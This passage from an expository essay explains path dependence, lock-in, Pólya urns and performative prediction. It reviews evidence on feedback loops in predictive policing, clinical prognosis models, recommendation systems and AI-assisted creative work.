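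Not every model explores too little. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, most of which did not work at all. On an artificial version of the problem, simple scripted strategies used 24 to 38 per cent of their measurements to retest candidates. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 per cent this way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14 per cent and often relied on a single lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol was close to the scripted range at 44 per cent. On data from a real protein, it also picked a better candidate than the best script did, though by an uncertain margin. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the record of their past tests, because Karim and Keon wanted to measure how the models themselves allocated their measurements.

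On the same protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested 2.4. Giving the models a tidier summary of past results hardly changed how often they repeated tests. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition and closed most of the gap between their final choices and those of a script that guessed at small changes to its best candidate. The models had been repeating tests largely because they had run out of new candidates to propose.

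## Path dependence: how early events decide which option wins

One failed trial could make the greedy help desk drop the better repair for good. Early luck can have a similarly lasting effect when many people choose one after another and each choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same option. Economists call this path dependence. The economic historian Paul David, who made the idea famous, defined a path-dependent sequence in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) as one in which events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

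*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) defines the term more strictly, separating the past's effect on the next few outcomes from its effect on the long-run mix of outcomes. People usually mean the second when they say that history matters. One can test for it by imagining the same process run many times from the same start. The process is path-dependent if early accidents lead the runs to lastingly different mixes of outcomes, but not if all the runs end up alike, however much they differed along the way.

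Narrowing can reinforce itself and last without being path dependent. In the town where half the applicants accept the model's gabled house and the other half copy last year's buildings, the gabled share climbs towards 100 per cent from any starting point, so every rerun ends the same way. If the model instead proposed whichever design led in its first year, a few early courtyard houses could make that design dominant instead.

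A path-dependent result need not be bad. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. If drivers don't mind which side they use, nobody is worse off because chance decided the convention.

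### How QWERTY won, on David's account

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and he spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. They moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

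According to David, there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Designs without typebars were appearing, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even as the original reason for it was disappearing.

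David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. A typewriter was worth little to an office unless typists knew its keyboard. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made it more worthwhile to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines more useful to offices. Manufacturers could change their layouts cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new one, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

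### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur (1989) modeled the general mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. "Increasing returns" means an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The numbers below are from the version of the model in Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*.

People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses once between technologies A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1 for everyone.

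At first people follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the 2 points of taste, and everyone chooses A from then on, even people who prefer B. If people still follow their taste when the lead is exactly 20, one technology gets this far ahead after 441 adopters on average. A lead of 21 among 441 people is a split of 231 to 210, so one technology can be certain to win while the market is still almost evenly divided.

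If the first ten people all happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 74 per cent. Reversing the result also gets more expensive as A's lead grows. A subsidy of just over 0.1 per person would win back the people who naturally prefer B when A leads by 21, but it would have to exceed 8 when A leads by 100. Without increasing returns, each technology would end up with about half the market on every run.

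Tastes are symmetrical in this version, so neither winner is a mistake. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters. People are locked in to the worse option, but this doesn't depend on chance, so A would win every rerun.

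### Which of these forces an algorithm has

Arthur attributes increasing returns partly to experience, since aircraft designs improve after people fly them, and partly to the benefit of sharing a standard. With the causes David identified, that makes four that could also favour an algorithm already in use.

| Source of increasing returns | Typewriters | A deployed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Experience or data | Makers improve machines that people use | Each use supplies data for retraining |
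| User habit | Typists memorise one layout | People learn which requests work |
| Integration | Machines must match typists' training | Forms and procedures rely on its outputs |
| Shared standards | Typists can move between offices | Organisations can compare the same scores |

The advantage of having more data may fade sooner than people assume. The error in an estimated average usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If 100 examples leave an error of 10 points, 10,000 leave an error of 1 point, and 20,000 leave an error of 0.7. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market once the gains from learning run out. But an option that nobody chooses never gets its first 100 examples, as happened with the greedy learner.

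Habit probably makes it less difficult to switch chatbots than keyboard layouts, because people can use the same English with a rival chatbot. Integration can be much harder to undo. For example, an agency may retrain its model but keep the old forms.

These forces can lock in a system without locking in its answers. A firm whose chatbot everyone uses can retrain it to recommend something else, but Remington could not teach the nation's typists a new keyboard layout. The answers lock in only if recommending something today makes the system more likely to recommend it later.

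### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of such feedback is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The colours could stand for two answers to a question, if a system recommends each answer in proportion to how often people have accepted it before. Researchers have also used urns to model police patrols, which generate crime records wherever officers go.

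The first draw is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3, and after another red the probability is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does each of the other two orders, so the total probability of drawing two reds and a blue is also 1/4. By symmetry, the probability of drawing exactly one red is 1/4, as is the probability of drawing none.

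This pattern continues. After *n* draws, any particular order containing *k* reds has probability

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the chance of exactly *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is.

The red share nevertheless settles on each run. If *r* of the urn's *N* balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is still *r*/*N*, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. Each new ball changes the share by less than 1/(*N* + 1), so the swings shrink as the urn fills. But the share can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and it is as likely to end up below 10 per cent as between 45 and 55 per cent.

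Most of the uncertainty about the final share of red disappears early. If seven of the first ten draws are red, the expected final share is about 67 per cent, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If 700 of the first 1,000 are red, it is about 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Page adds that the odds of the next draw depend only on the totals of past draws, not their order, so the urn is not path dependent in his strictest sense.

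Under this kind of feedback, chance matters most while the options are new and would do little to change an established norm. If the urn began with the planning office's 1,000 applications, the gabled share would typically end within a percentage point or so of 90 per cent. The urn also never gains a colour it did not start with, so it would never produce a new design, such as a house on stilts.

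Neither colour takes over completely in the basic urn, but stronger feedback changes that. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square of its count:

P(red) = *r*² / (*r*² + *b*²)

where *b* is the number of blue balls. After one red draw, the next is red with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3, and after two it is 9/10. There is a 54 per cent chance that a single colour wins every draw for ever. In the remaining cases, one colour still wins every draw from some point onwards. The same takeover happens with any power above 1, while with a power below 1 the shares return to half and half. David had this stronger feedback in mind for typewriters, and cited a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues to show that one keyboard would eventually take the whole market.

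When raters have a bias toward typical answers, preference tuning can act like raising each answer's probability to a power above 1 and rescaling, which increases the most common answer's share. If a developer trained each new model mainly on the previous model's answers and then tuned it the same way, the most common answer would tend to take over. Adding fresh human text or filtering for novelty would weaken this feedback.

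### Running history eight times

It is hard to tell whether early events decided a real case, because history runs only once. Page thinks petrol cars would have beaten steam and electric ones in almost every rerun, since petrol was easy to carry to a mostly rural population. Arthur suspects steam might have been the better technology if it had been developed equally, and that petrol won because of a temporary advantage between 1896 and 1898.

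*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by creating several histories at once. In the experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

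Showing the download counts widened the gap between hits and flops, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of showing them in random order. Salganik and colleagues used the independent group's choices to measure quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

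Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the story of any one technology. But it is evidence about low-stakes choices, since a listener risks almost nothing by trying a free song, and it does not show how long an undeserved hit would last. Salganik and Watts tested that in 2008 by reversing a popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

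### Which mistakes anyone could have avoided

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early events can have lasting effects, but doubt that they trap people in avoidable mistakes. In their classification (Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*), persistence may be harmless, as when someone always parts their hair on the side they first happened to choose. People may also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew, but would lose more than they gained by switching. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only where people knew of a better option that was worth the full cost of reaching it, and still did not take it. They call this third-degree path dependence, and say that the claimed examples from private markets lack empirical support.

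They think markets usually prevent people from getting stuck with the worse option. In the case where everyone chooses A although B would end up better, a firm that owned B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price later. And buyers who expected a hundred others to follow would choose B from the start. Puffert replies that the interesting cases are those in which nobody could foresee the payoffs, which is common with new technology.

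Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the evidence on QWERTY. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard, the Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The pair described their search for the Navy report in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy's tests, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY improved by only 28 per cent. But the report measured the two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY group's recorded gain by almost half or more. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies.

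A later government study by Earle Strong was less favourable to Dvorak. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten similar typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, and results from retraining typists do not settle which keyboard would suit beginners. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about who taught touch typing.

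QWERTY was probably a good design for its time. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that its designers came about as close as they could have in 1873 to the best solution to a temporary problem. The keyboard is therefore reasonable evidence that a solution can outlive its problem, but weak evidence that people are making a large, avoidable mistake. Laboratory evidence also favours those who doubt that markets get stuck with inferior products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

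British coal wagons are a stronger example of harmful lock-in. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that replacing the small, old wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have gained little until most of the small wagons were gone. They lasted until the government nationalised the collieries and railways after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the wagons as a convenient size for small deliveries, though Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries.

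The argument that markets correct such mistakes is weakest for norms, because it depends on somebody being able to profit from the better option, and nobody owns a moral norm. A reformer cannot sell a new norm at a loss to early adopters and make the money back later. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that inferior arrangements could last a long time in religious and social institutions, where people do not choose through a market.

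### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, in a paper of that name. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default will charge more interest, which makes a default more likely.

Suppose the share of borrowers who default is 6 per cent plus 0.4 times the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 20 per cent, 14 per cent default. The bank retrains its model on that result and forecasts 14 per cent, and 11.6 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10 per cent, where the forecast equals the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" when retraining on the data it helped create leaves it unchanged.

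Ten per cent is an accurate forecast, but not the best one available. If the bank had forecast no defaults and set its interest rates accordingly, only 6 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted. The average squared error would have been 0.06 instead of 0.09, because rarer defaults are easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this option because it fits the forecast to last year's data without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed those data.

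In symbols, let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when the model is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for its error on a case *z*. Retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over D(θₜ)

whereas the best model minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over D(θ), the data that it would itself bring about. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

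ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. The least curvature of the error around its minimum is γ, so a high γ means that the data determine the settings firmly. β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change. The condition means that people must react weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly the data determine its settings. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For the bank, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the distance falls to 40 per cent of its previous value each round, as it did when the default rate went from 14 to 11.6 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable model's settings are close to the best ones when ε is small enough.

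Under this condition the starting point makes no difference, so there is no path dependence, but a stronger reaction can create it. Suppose the bank charges a much higher interest rate whenever its forecast is above 15 per cent, and that 30 per cent of borrowers default at that rate, compared with 5 per cent at the normal rate. A bank that starts with a forecast of 10 per cent will retrain to 5 per cent and stay there, while one that starts at 20 per cent will settle at 30 per cent. Each bank's forecast matches its records perfectly, so neither would learn from them that the other outcome was possible.

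## What feedback has done in policing, medicine and recommendation

Police records can have the same gap as the two banks' records, because officers discover many crimes only in the places they patrol. If a program uses those records to choose where officers patrol next, it may keep sending them to the same streets. Hospitals and recommendation systems can run into the same problem. Most of the evidence comes from models whose rules the researchers chose, and much less from systems in use.

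### Patrols that create their own records

PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities have used, predicts crime with a method from the study of earthquakes. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate for its part of the city, as a tremor raises the risk of aftershocks, and the effect fades over time. The program flags the areas with the highest predictions, and officers give them extra attention the next day.

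In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population resembling the city's, and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would still have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They concluded that such a program is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

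So far the forecasts only copied the records and had no effect on them. To model a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crimes wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then estimated with increasing confidence that most crime happened in the areas it had already flagged. The 20 per cent figure was hypothetical, and nobody had measured how much extra crime officers would record.

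Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home, where the survey places them. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the study used drug crime because police records could be compared with a health survey. She added that the feedback loop does not depend on the survey, because even a perfectly representative record would become unrepresentative if police found extra crime wherever the program sent them. This is right, but the size of the distortion depends on how much extra crime the police find.

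### How a small difference can attract every patrol

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop with a version of the Pólya urn. One officer covers two districts, and each ball in the urn represents a recorded crime in one of them. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn determines which district the officer visits. A new ball for that district is added only if the officer finds a crime there.

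When crime is equally common in both districts, this is the basic urn, so the share of patrols settles at a level that depends on early luck. Even a small difference in crime changes that result. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time. If B already has 60 per cent of the balls, the ratio of B's balls to A's is 1.5 to 1. New balls arrive in the ratio 0.6 × 0.11 to 0.4 × 0.10, or 1.65 to 1. The ratio among new balls is always 10 per cent higher than the ratio already in the urn, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that it approaches 100 per cent, although B has only 52 per cent of the crime.

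The proof does not show how fast the drift happens, and in this example it is extremely slow. If both counts grow at their average rates, B's count is proportional to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If each district starts with ten balls, B gets twice as many patrols as A only when A has about 10,000 balls, which would take more than 700 years at one patrol a day. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few dozen patrols would matter more than the true difference in crime.

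Discarding old records speeds up the drift, because more of the remaining data then comes from recent patrols. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their urn model a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. They used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the first district 56.7 per cent of the time, but in the simulation its share climbed towards 100 per cent over 1,000 days.

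Residents' crime reports should limit the problem because they come in from both districts wherever the officer is. If the program gives these reports the same weight as crimes the officer discovers, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived puts the first district's eventual share at about 60 per cent, close to the correct 56.7. However, the formula assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself instead of the urn, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

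They also proposed correcting for this by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often officers visit the district. Suppose 90 per cent of patrols go to A and both districts have the same crime rate. Officers will find nine crimes in A for every one in B. If the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those in B, an average of 0.9 remains in each. A city could do this without changing the vendor's software, as long as it recorded which crimes officers had discovered and which residents had reported.

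With this correction, both the urn and the simulated PredPol moved towards the true crime rates, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. But the correction accounts only for how often officers visit a place. If they search people more aggressively in A than in B, A will still appear to have more crime than it does.

### What a trial in Los Angeles could detect

The main field evidence on bias comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day the researchers randomly picked either a map made by a PredPol-type algorithm or one made by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which they had.

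Black, Latino and white people each made up about the same share of arrests whether or not the algorithm chose the boxes that day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes when the algorithm chose them, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions. In the third, they were 8.5 per cent with the algorithm and 14.9 per cent without it. Total arrests did not rise in any division.

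This is reasonable evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not change who got arrested. It does not show that either method was fair, because the analysts may have had the same biases as the data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, which is a large gap because only about 1.6 per cent of the force's contacts with the public are arrests.

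The trial was also ill-suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars using crimes reported mostly by the public, so extra arrests could not feed into its forecasts. Because the maps changed at random from day to day, both methods presumably drew on the same growing record of crime, so a loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day.

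Lum and Isaac's result therefore conflicts with this one less than it seems to. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a program learns from arrests or from crimes that police pursue at their discretion, and drug possession is clearly such a crime.

With reported burglaries, feedback could work in the opposite direction. If patrols deter burglars in an area, residents will report fewer burglaries, the forecast for that area will fall and the patrols will move elsewhere. But the evidence for deterrence is mixed. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an average of 7.4 per cent when patrols used the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent when they used the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

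According to a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, several people who wrote the original 2015 report on the field trials had a financial stake in PredPol. The review also describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime. If patrols deter little crime, they also do little to correct the forecasts.

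### A forecast that doctors make come true

Doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for the patients most likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a forecasting model used this way can harm patients and still look accurate. In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, and decides to keep it for those with the best chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because their outlook is worse, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

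To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and it used to give all of them radiotherapy. The treatment makes no difference to survival in the first group but raises six-month survival in the second from 20 to 40 per cent. The model learns from the old records and forecasts survival of 60 per cent for slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent for fast-growing ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose forecast is above 50 per cent.

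| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, all treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. This is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. After the change, 75 per cent of survivors and a third of those who died had slow-growing tumours, so the score is 0.75 × 0.67 plus half of the 0.42 chance of a tie, or 0.71. The model's score has risen even though 20 people lost their six months because of the new policy.

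A different check, which tests calibration by comparing the model's forecasts with what happens, would at first detect a problem. The model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent survived. Many engineers would respond by retraining it on the new records. It would then forecast 20 per cent survival, 20 per cent would survive, and the model would pass both checks. Performative prediction allows this kind of stable but harmful outcome. Because the hospital no longer treats anyone with a fast-growing tumour, nothing in its new records could reveal the mistake.

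In a related result, Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to decide on treatment, then using it has not helped patients. Either the doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed treatment only for people to whom the change made no difference.

A useful model can also look worse once doctors use it. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The model's score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model only by this score might withdraw it, although its use had prevented 20 heart attacks.

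Van Amsterdam and colleagues present evidence from proofs and simulated patients. Their proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, and that the model adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient. In their simulations, the score sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects. They also describe a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. This doesn't establish that the Manchester score has harmed anyone, because some of the treatments avoided may be futile.

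To find out, researchers would have to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then comparing how all their patients fare. They criticise American and European regulators for focusing on whether models stay accurate. By that standard, regulators would have approved the harmful policy in the radiotherapy example.

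### What models predict for recommendations

Recommendation systems learn from what people watch or buy, which depends partly on earlier recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback with 100 users, whose tastes never changed, and a steady supply of new items. They measured homogenisation by how much two users' choices overlapped. For example, if two people have each watched 50 films and 25 of those are the same, they have watched 75 different films between them, so their overlap is a third. They compared this overlap with the overlap that recommendations based on perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would produce.

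The study's design separates a one-time effect from a self-reinforcing one. When each system was trained once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the baseline. When each system was retrained at every step on the choices it had influenced, the overlap kept growing, and users were no more satisfied. The users who got the least satisfaction from the system tended to be those whose choices had converged most. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to account for the system's influence reduced the overlap and raised satisfaction.

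Other simulations have produced conflicting results on how the loop affects the variety of one person's choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used data from Amazon and found that individual shoppers bought a wider range of things while total demand concentrated on a few popular products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) suggests that part of the conflict comes from what researchers compare. At the end of its simulations, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied habits than people who relied on them less. But when reliance was held constant and people were tracked over time, each person's variety fell with every system and dataset tested.

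### What happened to real audiences

In an early study that followed real users over time, Nguyen (2014) reports that people who kept using MovieLens, a film-recommendation website run by researchers, were recommended and rated a narrower range of films. A self-reinforcing loop would produce this pattern, but the range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them. This suggests that much of the narrowing came from people settling into their own tastes.

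Nguyen's team counted people as followers if they took recommendations in at least half of their successive batches of ten ratings, and compared them with people who never took any. The comparison was not randomised, so followers may have been more curious to begin with. The result still weakens claims that an algorithm caused narrowing on a platform when those claims don't examine people who don't use its suggestions.

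*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, some saw ten podcasts chosen to suit their taste in music, while others saw the ten most popular with people of their age, sex and country. The personalised group played 28.9 per cent more podcasts. Among people who played any, each person's listening was 11.5 per cent less varied in the personalised group, measured by entropy over 13 categories. However, differences between listeners were about 6 per cent larger in that group.

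These two results are compatible. Suppose four people listen to the same popular podcasts, half comedy and half true crime. If personal recommendations lead two of them to hear only comedy and the other two only true crime, each person's variety falls to zero and the group becomes more divided, but the group as a whole still listens to equal amounts of both. Recommendations can therefore reduce the diversity of what each person hears without reducing the diversity of what the group hears.

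Holtz and colleagues cite two other field experiments with conflicting results. In one, as in their own, personalisation narrowed individual choices. In the other, recommendations left individual variety unchanged or increased it, but made total consumption less varied. They attribute the conflict to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures of variety, which is plausible but makes it hard to predict how the next system will affect variety.

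The Spotify experiment did not test a feedback loop, because its recommendations came from data collected beforehand and did not change. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended, so a firm that dislikes the results can correct its course, as Holtz and colleagues point out. The fading is also some evidence that two weeks of personalised recommendations do not permanently change people's taste, although years of them might.

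In the largest recent test, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared Netflix subscribers who kept an old version of the recommender with others who received every improvement over 60 days in early 2025. More than 8.5 million people took part. The improvements increased viewing and reliance on recommendations, but shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The least popular titles gained very little.

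Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender favours hits when it has too little data about other films. A better algorithm needs less data to find the right audience for a moderately popular film, but obscure films still generate too little data and have too few potential fans. In this model, the bias towards popular films comes partly from weak inference, so better algorithms reduce it. All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, which is a reason for some caution. Their finding is consistent with an earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which estimated that the current system produces much more varied viewing than a popularity chart or an older algorithm would.

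The study compared newer and older recommenders, so it can't show whether either narrows viewing compared with no recommender. Earlier viewing had also shaped the recommendations that both groups saw. But the result is evidence against the simple prediction that a recommender with more influence will concentrate everyone's viewing on the same few hits.

### A loop that researchers traced in use

The clearest evidence of feedback through a live system comes from a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared users randomly assigned to the campaign with users who were not. Among those assigned to it, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. The increases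 lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the algorithm learned from the campaign. Before it, the algorithm had shown some users very little celebrity content, so it had few reactions to indicate that they liked it. They call this an "inaction zone", in which a system has too little evidence to change its policy. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the algorithm then showed those users more related videos.

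Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the lasting increase. The algorithm's role is less certain, because people might have kept watching out of habit. Luo and colleagues examined what the platform showed people afterwards and compared users who had previously seen more or less celebrity content. The pattern fitted their explanation better than persuasion or novelty. The contrast with Spotify also fits, since recommendations there did not update and the effects soon faded. However, the two services differ in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

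This loop did not obviously narrow people's choices. It began when the platform showed people something they had been missing, much as Google's reserved slots for little-watched videos did. Any narrowing came earlier, when the algorithm failed to detect an interest, much as the greedy help desk failed to find the better repair. Luo and colleagues inferred that earlier state from the change they observed when it ended.

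### How much of the loop anyone has observed

None of these field studies showed a complete feedback loop in which narrowing reinforced itself. The Los Angeles trial used data that arrests could not affect, and the Spotify experiment kept its recommendations fixed. MovieLens users' choices did narrow over time, but more so when they ignored the recommendations. Luo and colleagues came closest. They found good evidence that a live system learned from behaviour it had helped to cause, but they followed only one such change, not a series.

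This is weak evidence that such loops are rare, because ordinary experiments are poor at detecting them. Treated and untreated users often share one algorithm, which makes the two groups harder to compare, as the shared library did in ordinary trials of exploration. An experiment that lasts a few weeks may also end before the system has learned over many rounds. In the urn with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, a year of observation would show little except random variation.

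A platform could run the decisive test by giving two random groups of users separate copies of the same recommender. It would retrain one copy on everything its users chose, and the other only on what its users chose from a small set of randomly selected items. If the feedback loop narrows choices by itself, the gap in variety between the groups should widen with each round of retraining, as it did in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. A gap that appeared in the first round and then stayed the same would suggest a one-time effect.

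## Whether people who use AI produce more similar work

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing things, a chatbot helps people make new ones. If it gives thousands of users much the same first suggestion and most of them keep it, their stories, designs and programs will become more alike, even if they never see each other's work.

Models often give similar answers. In an informal test that Salon (2025) published, ChatGPT recommended one of the same two Baskin-Robbins ice cream flavours 96 times out of 100.

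Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, proposes that people keep such suggestions because they can easily see whether a text is well made but cannot see what the chatbot gave everyone else, so they never ask whether someone else would get essentially the same result. This is a theory, not a new finding, though Mikeda cites some support for it. In an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, people who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas took 48 per cent of the responsibility for them, compared with 64 per cent among people who did not use it.

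Keeping a good suggestion is a sensible choice for each user, and the harm, if there is any, falls on the group.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

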